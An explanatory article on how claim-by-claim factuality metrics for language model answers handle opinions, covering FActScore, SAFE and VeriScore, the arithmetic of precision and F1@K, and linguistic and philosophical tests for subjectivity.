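# Separating Subjective from Objective Statements Before Fact-Checking Language Model Output

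## How model output is fact-checked claim by claim

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer many questions with several paragraphs that mix correct and incorrect statements. To measure an answer's accuracy, researchers usually split it into short claims, check each claim against evidence such as Wikipedia or web search results, and report the share that the evidence supports. This works for statements of fact, but answers also contain praise, advice and value judgments, which such evidence cannot confirm or refute. Many evaluation systems therefore try to remove these statements before checking. This requires a rule for telling the two kinds of statement apart and a way to apply it to thousands of claims, often using another language model.

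A claim here is a short statement taken from a longer text and judged on its own. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit, because a single verdict on a sentence that gets a birthplace right and a date wrong would hide either the correct fact or the error. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that the average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and that about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

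### From answer to score

A model first answers a prompt. A second model, or the same one under different instructions, then splits the answer into claims. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) print their instructions for this step in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. Each claim should hold one independent fact, normally as subject, verb and object, and should repeat the subject's name where the text had "he" or "it". One example in their prompt splits a single sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight claims. One piece of knowledge counts three times, because the last three claims are that Collins was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the Command Module Pilot in 1969.

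Current models do this step well on encyclopedic topics. Two of the researchers read 410 claims by hand and found one that misstated the answer, 13 that made sense only with the surrounding text, and three omissions. However, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) argue in *TriQua* that one-fact sentences often lose context needed to check them, while broader statements are too coarse to grade. Their system therefore attaches qualifiers to the more complex claims.

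The pipeline then gathers evidence for each claim by looking it up in a fixed source or sending its text to a search engine. Many systems keep only the search snippets, some 20 to 40 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *FaStfact* that these snippets often contain too little information to judge a claim, and their own system fetches the full web pages.

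A language model then compares the claim with the evidence and returns a label, in most systems "supported" or "unsupported". An unsupported claim is one that the evidence did not back, but it may still be true. In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), annotators judged 320 claims against search results. The evidence supported 176 claims, contradicted nine and was inconclusive for the other 135. Song, Kim and Iyyer then merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one unsupported class.

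These steps take a lot of computation. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VERIFASTSCORE* that answers averaged 14 sentences and 23 claims. The pipeline they set out to speed up needed 14 calls to the extraction model, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verification model, which took about 100 seconds per answer.

The last step aggregates the labels. Factual precision is the number of supported claims, S, divided by the number of scored claims, T:

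P = S / T

Min and colleagues compute this score for every answer and average it over the prompts that the model did not decline. For ChatGPT, with declined prompts included, 50.0% of the labels were "supported", 27.5% "not supported" and 8.3% "irrelevant", and the remaining 14.2% were abstentions. Dividing 50.0% by the 85.8% that were not abstentions gives 58.3%, the published score. Irrelevant claims evidently stay in the denominator and lower the score.

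Min and colleagues also state the formula's three assumptions: whether the source supports a claim is not debatable, every claim counts equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Opinions violate the first assumption.

Precision alone also favors answers that make few claims. Several later metrics therefore combine it with a recall term, min(1, S/K), where S is the number of supported claims and K is a target number of claims, often the median for that kind of question. The combined score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If K is 20, an answer with five claims, all supported, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25, and an F1@K of 0.4.

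### FActScore, SAFE and what followed

FActScore established the method in 2023. Min and colleagues asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check each claim against English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. The procedure is still current, though those systems are long out of date. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human score.

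Min and colleagues tested FActScore on biographies because these consist largely of specific, objective statements and Wikipedia covers people well. This choice was also their main way of dealing with opinions, since biographies contain few of them. They warned that the score does not apply where the facts are nuanced, open-ended or debatable.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, extended the method to open-ended questions and replaced Wikipedia with web search. A language model splits the answer into individual facts, rewrites them to make vague references explicit, drops those it considers irrelevant to the question, issues search queries for the rest, and checks each one against the results. SAFE's extraction prompt came from FActScore almost unchanged. Song and colleagues object that SAFE's developers tested it only on FActScore's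 biographies, despite its broader scope.

Most of the newer systems keep the same basic structure. VeriScore (Song and colleagues, 2024) extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable, and is now commonly used. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) re-runs five training methods meant to make models more accurate and uses VeriScore to compare the resulting long answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main metric. VeriFastScore (Rajendhran and colleagues) trains one small model to extract and verify all claims in a single pass. It is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, and the two metrics' scores for individual answers correlate at 0.80. FaStfact reduces the number of searches by having the extraction model judge claims from its own knowledge when its confidence is high. *ElementCheck* (2026) uses SAFE and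 these three successors as baselines.

FActScore remains in use. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt it to run on openly available models and obtained a 0.99 correlation with the original results. Bouchard and colleagues applied FActScore's grading to biographies and to 400 new questions on chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Before evaluating the claims, they had a model label each one objective or subjective and kept only the objective ones. OpenAI also measures factuality by counting claims. In *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart that covers its GPT-5 models, 4.5% of claims from gpt-5-thinking were incorrect, compared with 12.7% from the older o3.

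None of these numbers measures truth directly. Min and colleagues define support relative to a source that users trust, so the scores depend on which source is chosen. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the evidence source, the judging model or the recall target affected the results more than any of the five training methods did.

### A worked example

Suppose a model, asked about Marie Curie, answers: "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in two sciences. She was the most inspiring scientist of her age, and her work was important for medicine." Decomposition gives three claims:

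1. Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in two sciences.
2. Marie Curie was the most inspiring scientist of her age.
3. Marie Curie's work was important for medicine.

The first claim is easy to check. Reference works list Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes in physics (1903) and chemistry (1911), so a verifier will mark the claim as supported.

No evidence could settle the second statement. A search might find a poll that ranks Curie first, but that would only show how the people polled ranked her. A reader who finds Einstein more inspiring has not made a factual error.

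The third claim is borderline. Doctors used radium to treat tumors, and Curie organized mobile X-ray units during the First World War, so a fact-checker would know where to look for evidence and would find plenty. But "important" is a judgment about how much this work mattered. Bouchard and colleagues list the word among the evaluative terms their classifier should watch for, and a model that follows their instructions might well remove the claim. *AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024) instead counts a statement as verifiable if it gives a fact-checker enough specific information to go on. It accepts "MIT is one of the best universities in the world" because rankings and surveys exist. Claim 3 would probably pass as well, so two careful teams could score the same answer on different sets of claims.

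### Objective, verifiable and check-worthy

Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating objectivity, verifiability and check-worthiness as the same property. A statement is objective if its truth does not depend on the taste or values of whoever judges it. A subjective statement expresses a judgment, preference or evaluation, so evidence alone cannot settle it. A claim is verifiable if obtainable evidence could support or refute it, and check-worthy if it is also important or doubtful enough to be worth checking.

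| Claim | Objective | Verifiable | Check-worthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in two sciences. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marie Curie won three Nobel Prizes. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marie Curie was the most inspiring scientist of her age. | No | No | No |
| Marie Curie's work was important for medicine. | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Julius Caesar ate bread on 1 March 50 BC. | Yes | No | No |
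| 3.2 is a number. | Yes | Yes | No |

The second row is objective even though it is false. The term "atomic facts" can obscure this distinction, since Min and colleagues use it for their units whether or not Wikipedia supports them. The prompt in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), an entry in a competition on detecting opinion in text, is clearer because it counts factual information as objective "even if the information is debatable or controversial". The distinction matters because a filter that removed false claims as "not facts" would delete the errors the score is meant to count.

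A statement can be objective without being verifiable. Whether Caesar ate bread for breakfast on a particular day is a matter of fact, but probably no surviving record could settle it. A filter can rarely detect this problem in advance. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2024), in *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking*, point out that whether evidence exists becomes clear only once someone searches for it, so systems that detect verifiable claims often ignore whether evidence is available and look for assertions about the real world. The claim about Caesar would pass such a filter and then most likely be marked unsupported.

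Objective claims can be hard to check even when the evidence exists. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark built from claims in peer reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5-mini to sort 800 claims into 444 objective and 356 subjective ones. Two models labeled whether the paper supported each claim, and their disagreements went to arbitration for 41.4% of the objective claims and 38.2% of the subjective ones. The gap is small, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if objective claims were easier to check. To confirm that a paper reports a particular figure, a labeler has to find one passage in a long manuscript, and labelers that retrieve different passages reach different verdicts.

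Some claims are verifiable but do not need checking, such as "3.2 is a number", which Song and colleagues found among the claims that SAFE's method extracted. A less clear case is "my friend had a coffee this morning for breakfast", which *Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) gives as a claim that may not be worth checking. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga would exclude it one step earlier, because they do not count claims about personal experience as verifiable.

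Check-worthiness also varies with the audience and the date. Ni and colleagues cite the statement that human-induced climate change is an immediate and severe threat, which a climate scientist may find self-evident and a skeptic may want checked. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018) explains that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, left importance out of its labeling scheme because personal bias affects it. Older datasets did not always separate check-worthiness from verifiability. In data from a 2021 competition, Ni and colleagues found a tweet accusing Democrats and the media of using the coronavirus to scare people. It was labeled check-worthy, although no evidence could establish the alleged intention. A tweet reporting that Italy's prime minister had announced a national lockdown was labeled not check-worthy, even though anyone could look it up. A classifier trained on labels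 like these would keep some opinions and discard some facts, so it cannot replace a classifier that separates objective from subjective statements.

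## What opinions do to a factuality score

A pipeline that keeps opinions has to label them "supported" or "unsupported" like any other claim. If the search results don't support an opinion, it gets the same label as a wrong birth date, and the score falls even though the opinion isn't a factual error. Some models produce more opinions than others, so this error skews comparisons between them.

### Two models

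Suppose model A answers a set of questions with 20 claims. Sixteen are objective, and the evidence supports 12 of these. The other four are opinions, and the grader (the model that compares claims with evidence) marks all four unsupported. Model B also makes 20 claims, all objective, and the evidence supports 14.

With the opinions included, A scores 12/20 = 0.60 and B scores 14/20 = 0.70, so B looks more accurate. Without them, A scores 12/16 = 0.75 and B stays at 0.70, which reverses the ranking. The new ranking is the right one for a measure of accuracy because a larger share of A's checkable claims are supported.

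A would lose its lead with only two opinions instead of four. One opinion gives 12/17 = 0.71, which is still ahead of B, but two give 12/18 = 0.67.

More generally, let p be the precision on objective claims, s the share of all claims that are opinions, and g the share of those opinions that the grader marks as supported. The unfiltered precision is then

P = (1 − s)p + sg

and it differs from p by s(g − p). Opinions pull the score down if the grader supports them less often than it supports objective claims, and push it up if it supports them more often. For model A, s is 0.2, p is 0.75 and g is 0, which gives 0.60.

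The size of s depends on the topic. Counts in the study by Bouchard and colleagues give a rough estimate for one model, Llama 4 Maverick. Its 500 biographies averaged 21.65 claims each, or about 10,800 in total, and one of the analyses included 7,972 objective claims. If the filter explains the whole difference, it removed about 26% of the claims. The same calculation for the 400 questions on science and geography gives 3%. Biographies usually contain few opinions, so 26% is high, and the classifier may also have removed some objective claims.

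The model's precision on the remaining biography claims was 0.686. If the excluded 26% had been kept and all counted as unsupported, precision would have been about 0.51. That 18-point drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the five models on these biographies (0.792 and 0.647). On the science and geography questions, the drop would have been about two points.

### When the grader credits opinions

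The opposite error occurs when an opinion also appears in the source. Bouchard and colleagues instructed their grader to judge only whether the given text supports the claim, ignoring differences in wording. Their decomposition prompt includes the example claim "Emory University has a strong athletics program". If the reference article on Emory praised its athletics in similar terms, a grader following these instructions would reasonably answer yes, but this would confirm only that the article's writer held the same opinion. Their objectivity filter limits this risk, but a team that copied the grading prompt without the filter would face it.

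If the grader credits all four of model A's opinions, A scores 16/20 = 0.80, which is too high. If it credits three, A gets the correct score of 0.75, but only by coincidence. The same 20 claims can score anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80 depending on how the grader treats four statements that have no correct label. Grading opinions also rewards conventional ones, since praise that many websites repeat is easier to find in a search than an unusual judgment.

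Removing claims sometimes lowers scores in practice. When Amatya and colleagues removed claims that were irrelevant to the question, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a second benchmark, Alpaca-Fact, for the training methods that produce long answers. Precision can fall after a removal only if the evidence supported the removed claims more often than the remaining ones. These claims were irrelevant rather than subjective, but the same arithmetic applies to removing subjective claims.

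The error can go in either direction, so no fixed correction will repair an unfiltered score. Researchers instead remove opinions from both the numerator and the denominator. In *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) had a model use a Wikipedia article to label each claim true, false or subjective, then dropped the subjective ones "to avoid ambiguity". *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) also keeps only objective claims, because a reference text cannot definitively verify the others. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), human annotators gave opinions a separate label, "Unevaluable". Filtering before checking also saves money. Human verification in that project cost about $7.50 per claim, so checking model A's four opinions would have cost $30 without settling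 whether any of them was correct.

### How opinions change F1@K

Opinions also distort F1@K, the harmonic mean of precision and the recall term min(1, S/K), where K is the target number of claims. With S supported claims out of T scored claims, and S no larger than K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (T + K)

An opinion that the grader rejects adds one to T, as it does in plain precision. It can also raise K. For VeriScore, Song and colleagues set K for each type of question to the median number of claims per answer across all the tested models, which includes any opinions that the extraction step lets through.

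Suppose the comparison includes only models A and B, and each has written one answer. If we count opinions, both answers contain 20 claims and K is 20. If we leave opinions out, the answers contain 16 and 20 claims, and K is 18.

| | Opinions counted | Opinions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, model A | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Precision, model B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| F1@K, model A | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| F1@K, model B | 0.70 | 0.74 |

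Model B wrote no opinions, but its F1@K is four points lower when A's opinions count, because they raise K, the number of claims expected of every model. B has 14 supported claims to A's 12, so it leads on F1@K in both columns. The filter only narrows that lead from ten points to three, so a team should check how the filter affects the metric it reports.

Extra opinions don't change the median, K, if they are all in answers that were already the longest. But when answers are short, a small change in K affects the score a lot. For FreshQA, a set of questions that mostly need brief answers, Song and colleagues got a K of 4. An answer with four claims, all supported, scores a perfect 1. If other models' opinions raised K to 6, the same answer would score 0.8.

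Even without opinions, K is a weak point of the metric. Amatya and colleagues found that a different pool of models, and hence a different median, shifted F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Song and colleagues themselves note that the metric favors longer outputs. On FreshQA, the evidence supported 74.7% of all the claims from GPT-4o and 72.7% of those from Claude 3 Haiku, but GPT-4o averaged only 3.39 claims per answer and scored 58.2, against 77.9 for Haiku. (VeriScore multiplies F1@K by 100.)

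*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects K as a "semi-arbitrary constant" and instead reports precision alongside the number of supported claims, so one model's opinions cannot affect another's result. *Only Say What You Know* describes K as the number of correct claims expected in a domain. If a team estimates that number from supported claims alone, opinions the fact-checker rejects will not raise K, but opinions it marks as supported still will.

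*Beyond Precision* (2026) replaces K with a list of facts relevant to the question and has a model judge whether the answer covers each one. The score then no longer depends on other models' answers, provided the list contains no opinions. However, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes defining the complete set of expected facts for open-ended questions as infeasible, so many teams still use K.

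### VeriScore

Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that FActScore and SAFE extract everything in an answer, including examples and hypotheticals, because they assume that every claim is verifiable. They said this can unfairly penalize a model when the pipeline adds up the labels. In one of their examples, an answer compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero's cape, and SAFE's method extracted the comparison as a claim to check.

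VeriScore instead extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state, with any details of time, place or relation needed to identify what the claim is about. An event is a change of state, as in "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." A state is a condition that holds, as in "Westborough is a town in Worcester, MA."

Opinions can meet this definition, since "the film is beautiful" also describes a state. The extraction prompt excludes them by requiring each fact to be verifiable against reliable external sources and by listing what to leave out: stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, subjective statements, suggestions, advice and instructions. Song and colleagues call theirs a working definition and give an example that is hard to classify, a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 championship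 "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. The sentence could describe one state, or an event and two states.

Extraction uses a sliding window. The model receives one marked sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after it, and extracts claims only from the marked sentence. It uses the surrounding sentences to replace words like "he" or "the company" with a name. For answers to questions, the prompt also includes the question. If the marked sentence contains nothing to check, the model outputs "No verifiable claim."

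One worked example in the prompt shows how to handle a mixed statement, which joins a checkable part to an evaluative or speculative part. The example sentence quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett as saying "you can't get your youth back" and adds that NBA history might have been different had he played elsewhere. The only claim to extract is that Garnett said those words.

This single step replaces SAFE's separate extraction, rewriting and relevance check. The relevance check is no substitute for an opinion filter. Song and colleagues applied the check to 211 claims from five texts. It removed 11% of them, but 58% of the removed claims were relevant, and the rest were tautologies or not claims at all.

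#### The comparison with SAFE

To test the extraction step, Song and colleagues took 15 texts from each of eight sources, including Wikipedia, web pages, stories, Reddit posts about personal conflicts, answers to history questions, and biographies. They extracted claims from each text with both methods, using GPT-4 for half of the texts and Claude 3 Opus for the other half. Three annotators saw each text with its two lists of claims side by side and chose the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content.

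This produced 360 judgments. The annotators preferred SAFE's list in 26 of them, and in 19 of those the preference was slight. All three agreed on 99 of the 120 texts. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several labellers after correcting for chance, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators clearly preferred VeriScore's lists even on biographies, which FActScore's original prompt was written for.

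According to the annotators' comments, this was because SAFE's lists contained subjective content, such as "I am 1000% better", and private experience, such as "My grandpa assembled a TV". Some claims were too vague to check, such as "All My Sons has key themes", and others overlapped. From one passage about Longwood House, SAFE's method extracted four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. The last two repeat a single opinion, so an unfiltered score would count it twice.

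The result is strong evidence that VeriScore produces better lists, but it does not show how well VeriScore recognizes opinions. The annotators judged whole lists, which also differed in repetition, vagueness and unresolved pronouns. Nobody labeled individual claims as objective or subjective, so the study has no rate for false exclusions (objective claims the filter drops) or false inclusions (opinions it lets through). To save time and money, Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed a few of the worst claims.

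#### Verifiable claims by type of text

Song and colleagues then ran the extractor on answers to 200 prompts from each of eight domains and divided the number of verifiable claims by the number of sentences. The table shows these ratios alongside the values of K from their later comparison of 16 models.

| Type of text | Verifiable claims per sentence | K |
|---|---|---|
| Stories from writing prompts | 0.03 | 1 |
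| Conversations that users shared (ShareGPT) | 0.92 | 11 |
| Short factual questions (FreshQA) | 1.00 | 4 |
| Explanations for laypeople (ELI5) | 1.71 | 21 |
| History questions (AskHistorians) | 1.90 | 21 |
| Biographies | 2.08 | 26 |
| Questions on objects and concepts (LongFact) | 2.24 | 32 |
| Continuations of non-fiction books | 2.31 | 24 |

The order is what a reader would expect, which suggests that the extractor's output depends on the kind of text. The stories are the clearest case for filtering. In the later comparison, GPT-4o's stories averaged almost 49 sentences, so a pipeline that extracted everything would check dozens of invented events against web search and rate the model as very inaccurate. The low ratios reflect fiction, advice and instructions as well as opinions.

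The stories also provide rare evidence of false inclusions. Song and colleagues read the few claims that the pipeline extracted from stories by two models, and judged that 29% of those from GPT-4o and 17% of those from the much smaller Gemma 2B could not be checked even in principle, so they should not have been extracted. Fiction is an extreme case, but Rajendhran and colleagues found that VeriScore and their own faster successor to it both occasionally extract unverifiable claims from ordinary answers.

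In the main comparison, which left out FreshQA and the stories, GPT-4o scored highest with an average of 66.5, and the best open-weight model, Mixtral 8x22B, reached 58.5. Newer models have replaced both, so these scores matter less now than the finding that models ranked differently from one domain to another. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.83 between the biography ranking and the overall average, but only 0.56 between the shared-conversation ranking and that average. A model's score on biographies is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in ordinary chat, where answers contain fewer checkable claims.

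Even after filtering, an unsupported claim may be true. Amatya and colleagues compared VeriScore's verdicts with those of two annotators on claims where the annotators agreed. VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

### What people ask to have checked

People also often bring fact-checkers statements that evidence cannot settle. In *What do people want to fact-check?*, Ghafouri, Sallami and colleagues (2026) invited online participants to submit statements they were unsure about to an AI fact-checking system. After excluding people who failed an attention check, they had 2,473 statements from 457 participants. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, labeled 64.3% of the statements directly verifiable, 14.3% verifiable only through expert interpretation, and 21.4% unverifiable. The study's summary gives the last figure as "roughly one in four", but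 it is closer to one in five.

Most of these unverifiable statements were probably not opinions. The category includes predictions, such as "JD Vance will run for President in 2028", and rumors without an empirical basis. In a separate labeling by form, only 4.5% of all statements were normative, which means they openly expressed a value judgment or a view of what should happen. The model labeled 63% of these unverifiable, or about 3% of all statements. The normative label excluded statements with only an implied moral tone, so the true share of opinions is likely somewhat higher. The model also had to choose "unverifiable" in most doubtful cases, and no human checked its labels, so the 21.4% is best read as a rough estimate.

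Even so, the contrast with FEVER, a widely used benchmark of claims derived from Wikipedia, is large. The same model labeled only 3.1% of a FEVER sample as unverifiable and none of it as normative. A developer who tests a pipeline only on FEVER would hardly notice a missing filter.

In the same study, one fact-checker scored every statement from 0 (false or unsupported) to 1 (true or well supported). Unverifiable statements averaged 0.40, compared with 0.61 for directly verifiable ones. The 0.40 average could mean that the system gave most of them middling scores, or that it accepted some and rejected others. Either way, the scores look like judgments about the facts. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that such tools alert users when evidence cannot resolve a statement.

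*Fact-check?* (2026), a study of posts that users asked the chatbot Grok to verify, reports that Grok judged 51.4% of the posts true, counting only posts that received a true or false answer. Readers need that qualification to interpret the percentage, and they need a similar one for a filtered factuality score.

### Does the filter let models escape scrutiny?

A reasonable objection to filtering out opinions is that they can do harm. A model that calls an untested remedy "the best choice for back pain" may mislead a patient more than one that gets a date wrong, but if a filter deletes the sentence, the score won't reflect it.

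But keeping the sentence would not measure the harm either. The recommendation would count as one unsupported claim, the same as a harmless remark about a sunset, or as a supported claim if a website happened to recommend the same thing. Factual precision measures only whether the factual statements in an answer are supported. Assessing whether the advice is sound or the judgments are fair requires a separate evaluation with its own criteria.

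The filter hides how much of the answer the score covers, so anyone who publishes a filtered score should also publish the share of claims removed. Model A's result would then read "0.75 on 16 of 20 claims, 20% removed as subjective", and model B's "0.70 on 20 of 20". A model that scored 0.75 on only four of 20 claims would have the same precision as A, but readers could see that most of its output went unchecked. The removed share would also give them a first warning if the classifier was deleting facts, or if a model had learned to write opinions in place of facts it might get wrong. *Peerify* offers a subset of only factual claims alongside the full benchmark, so that users can report both results.

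If an answer consists entirely of opinions, the filter leaves nothing to score and precision becomes 0/0. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues give an answer without claims a factuality of 1 and also report its informativeness, which is 0. Amatya and colleagues give such answers a precision of 0. Leaving these answers out raised the precision of FAITH, one of the training methods they tested, from 0.101 to 0.781 on Alpaca-Fact. A report should therefore state how many answers had no claims left and how they were scored.

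## Four cues for telling objective from subjective statements

Anyone who removes opinions from a list of claims needs a way to recognize them. Bouchard and colleagues give their classifier two definitions and four questions. They define objective statements as information that evidence can prove true or false, and subjective statements as judgments or perspectives that may vary between individuals. They then ask the model to consider:

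- whether the statement contains verifiable facts or measurable data
- whether it includes evaluative terms such as "good", "beautiful", "worst" or "important"
- whether different people could reasonably disagree about it
- whether it presents information that exists independently of human judgment

The model must answer with one word, "objective" or "subjective". The choice is easy for many claims because the cues agree. "Mount Everest is 8,849 meters high" contains a measurement and no evaluative term, few people dispute it, and the mountain would be that high even if nobody had ever seen it. Nearly all the cues mark "Mount Everest is more beautiful than K2" as subjective. But the prompt has no instruction for claims on which the cues conflict, and each cue sometimes labels objective claims as subjective and subjective claims as objective.

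### Measurable data

Measurements are a good sign of objectivity because other people can repeat them. Two surveyors should get the same height for Everest even if they disagree about whether it is beautiful. Dates, counts and amounts are also specific enough to search for.

However, some numbers don't measure anything. "I am 1000% better", one of the claims that annotators disliked in SAFE's lists, has no unit or procedure behind it, so the figure only emphasizes "better". "At 200 minutes, the film is too long" is harder to classify because it mixes a measurement with an opinion. The running time doesn't settle whether the film is too long, but a classifier that looks for data may treat the complaint as objective along with the number.

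Many objective claims contain no data. "Brutus stabbed Caesar" has no number in it, and neither do most claims about who taught, married or succeeded whom. The prompt covers these claims by mentioning "verifiable facts" as well as measurable data, but that wording is nearly circular because the model's task is to decide whether the claim is a matter of fact.

The word "facts" could also lead a model to call false claims subjective, because in everyday English a false claim is not a fact. The prompt's definition reduces this risk by including statements that evidence can prove false, but its list of examples ends with "established facts", which suggests that only true claims are objective. Asking whether evidence could show the statement to be true or false would be safer.

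### Evaluative terms

Decomposing the output into short claims makes evaluative words easier to spot, because a short claim usually expresses its evaluation in a single word. If that word is "beautiful" or "worst", the claim is probably an opinion.

But many evaluative words also have technical or official uses:

- "The difference was statistically significant" reports that a calculated probability fell below an agreed threshold, often 5%.
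- "She won Best Actress" names a prize.
- "Copper is a good conductor" describes how easily current flows through the metal.

A convention defines the word in each of these claims, so applying it doesn't require taste. A classifier that relies on the words alone will therefore wrongly exclude many claims in medicine, statistics, and biographies that list awards.

A claim can also be subjective without containing any of the listed words. Examples are "Everyone should see Rome once", "The film drags in the second half", and the earlier "Emory University has a strong athletics program", since "strong" is not among the six words that Bouchard and colleagues list. A capable model will extend the list to similar words, but which words count as similar then depends on the model.

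A filter should not treat "I think" or "in my view" as proof that a claim is subjective, because people also have opinions about matters of fact. Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, distinguishes opinion in general from taste, which people express with words like "fun" and "tasty". Someone who tries a chili and concludes that it contains pork is giving an opinion, but an analysis of the chili could settle the question. There seems to be no fact of the matter about whether the chili is tasty, so no analysis could prove that it is.

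One possible test for a subjective statement is whether the speaker can add "for" and a person, as in "Roller coasters are fun for Mary". This test fails on "John baked a cake for Mary", which is grammatical even though baking is not a matter of taste. Duff (2019) lists a test that uses the verb "find". "Jay finds the roller coaster fun" sounds natural, while "Jay finds the roller coaster 100 years old" does not. An annotator can apply this test in a few seconds, and it correctly identifies "Jay finds Curie's work important" as subjective. It fails on "The team found the difference statistically significant", because "find" can also mean "discover".

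Lasersohn saw little reason to expect a simple linguistic test, and suggested that philosophers might have to argue the status of such words case by case. Lasersohn's paper also leaves open whether its analysis covers "good" and "beautiful", the first two words on Bouchard and colleagues' list. Even the standard examples are disputed. *The tasty, the bold, and the beautiful* questions the common assumption that calling food tasty means calling it good or pleasing.

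#### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Some words do not fit neatly into a list of either subjective or objective terms. *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Väyrynen, 2016) surveys the philosophical debate about terms such as "cruel", "kind", "courageous" and "selfish". Philosophers call these terms thick because applying them involves both evaluation and substantial description. "Bad" and "right" are thin by comparison because they convey little about what an action was like.

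Calling a king cruel condemns him, but it also implies that he made people suffer. If he never hurt anyone, the speaker has made a factual mistake as well as an unfair judgment. The statement is therefore mixed, but a decomposition model has no obvious way to split it because a single adjective expresses both the judgment and the factual claim.

Philosophers disagree about whether the two parts can be separated. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hilary Putnam thought they could not, and gave "a cruel monarch" as an example. First Things' *Fact/Value Dichotomy* summarizes a related argument Putnam made against Rudolf Carnap, who had divided factual language into observational and theoretical terms. An onlooker can see a man beating a child but cannot see the cruelty itself, so "cruel" is not observational. It is not theoretical either, because someone who uses the word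 is not relying on a theory about the man's brain. If ordinary words like this fit neither category, the boundary between facts and values is less clear than Carnap supposed.

Putnam had earlier claimed that factual statements presuppose values. Bergström (2002), in *Putnam on the Fact-Value Dichotomy*, argues that this is mistaken and defends the distinction between facts and values. Their dispute matters less for a filter than one might expect. Even if nobody can separate the factual and evaluative parts of "cruel", an answer that calls a king cruel often also reports what he did. "The king had 300 prisoners executed" is an objective statement, and the pipeline can check it separately. If the answer contains only the adjective, removing the claim is better, because the grader would otherwise have to decide how much suffering counts as cruelty and what might excuse it.

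A sentiment detector would not solve the problem. Many writers believe that a thick term can be praise in one context and criticism in another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts*, which discusses rudeness as an example. Sentiment is also a poor guide to subjectivity in general, since a statement of fact such as "The tumor is malignant" can be bad news.

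### Reasonable disagreement

Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, separates matters of fact from matters of taste by contrasting how people respond to disagreement. Two people who disagree about how many others are in a room assume that one of them has miscounted and count again, but they usually don't try to settle whether sardines are tasty. A disagreement is faultless if one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In Kölbel's main example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso and Felicity thinks the opposite. Both know the paintings well and have thought about the question, and neither would improve her view by changing it.

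Some disagreements about taste can be faultless, but not all are. Kölbel mentions a man who misjudges an actress's looks because he has forgotten what she looked like, a mistake that a photograph would correct.

Bouchard and colleagues ask whether people could "reasonably disagree", which is a much easier condition to meet. Historians with the same evidence can reasonably disagree about whether lead poisoning contributed to the fall of Rome, even though it either did or didn't. In *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, Davis (2015) argues that two people with all the relevant information and the same standards can disagree without either making a mistake in reasoning, even though only one is right. In *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, Hu (2020) similarly argues that two people can both follow the norms for forming beliefs while one of them believes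 something false.

A filter that removed every claim open to reasonable disagreement would remove contested claims about science and history, which readers have good reason to want checked.

Values that nearly everyone shares cause the opposite error. Hardly any reasonable person disputes that genocide is wrong, but you can't confirm it with a search engine the way you can confirm a death toll. Consensus also changes over time. "The Earth revolves around the Sun" would have been controversial in medieval Europe, but a classifier should still have labeled it objective.

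#### Can both sides be right?

Kölbel also sets out a short proof that faultless disagreement is impossible. In plain words, it runs as follows:

1. A believes a proposition p, and B believes not-p.
2. If p, then what B believes is not true.
3. If not-p, then what A believes is not true.
4. Believing something that is not true is a mistake.
5. Therefore either A or B has made a mistake.

The same argument implies that one of the two diners is wrong about whether sardines are tasty. Some philosophers, whom Kölbel calls realists, accept this. Kölbel objects that the simplest version of realism can't explain why people recount what is in a room but don't investigate whether sardines are tasty.

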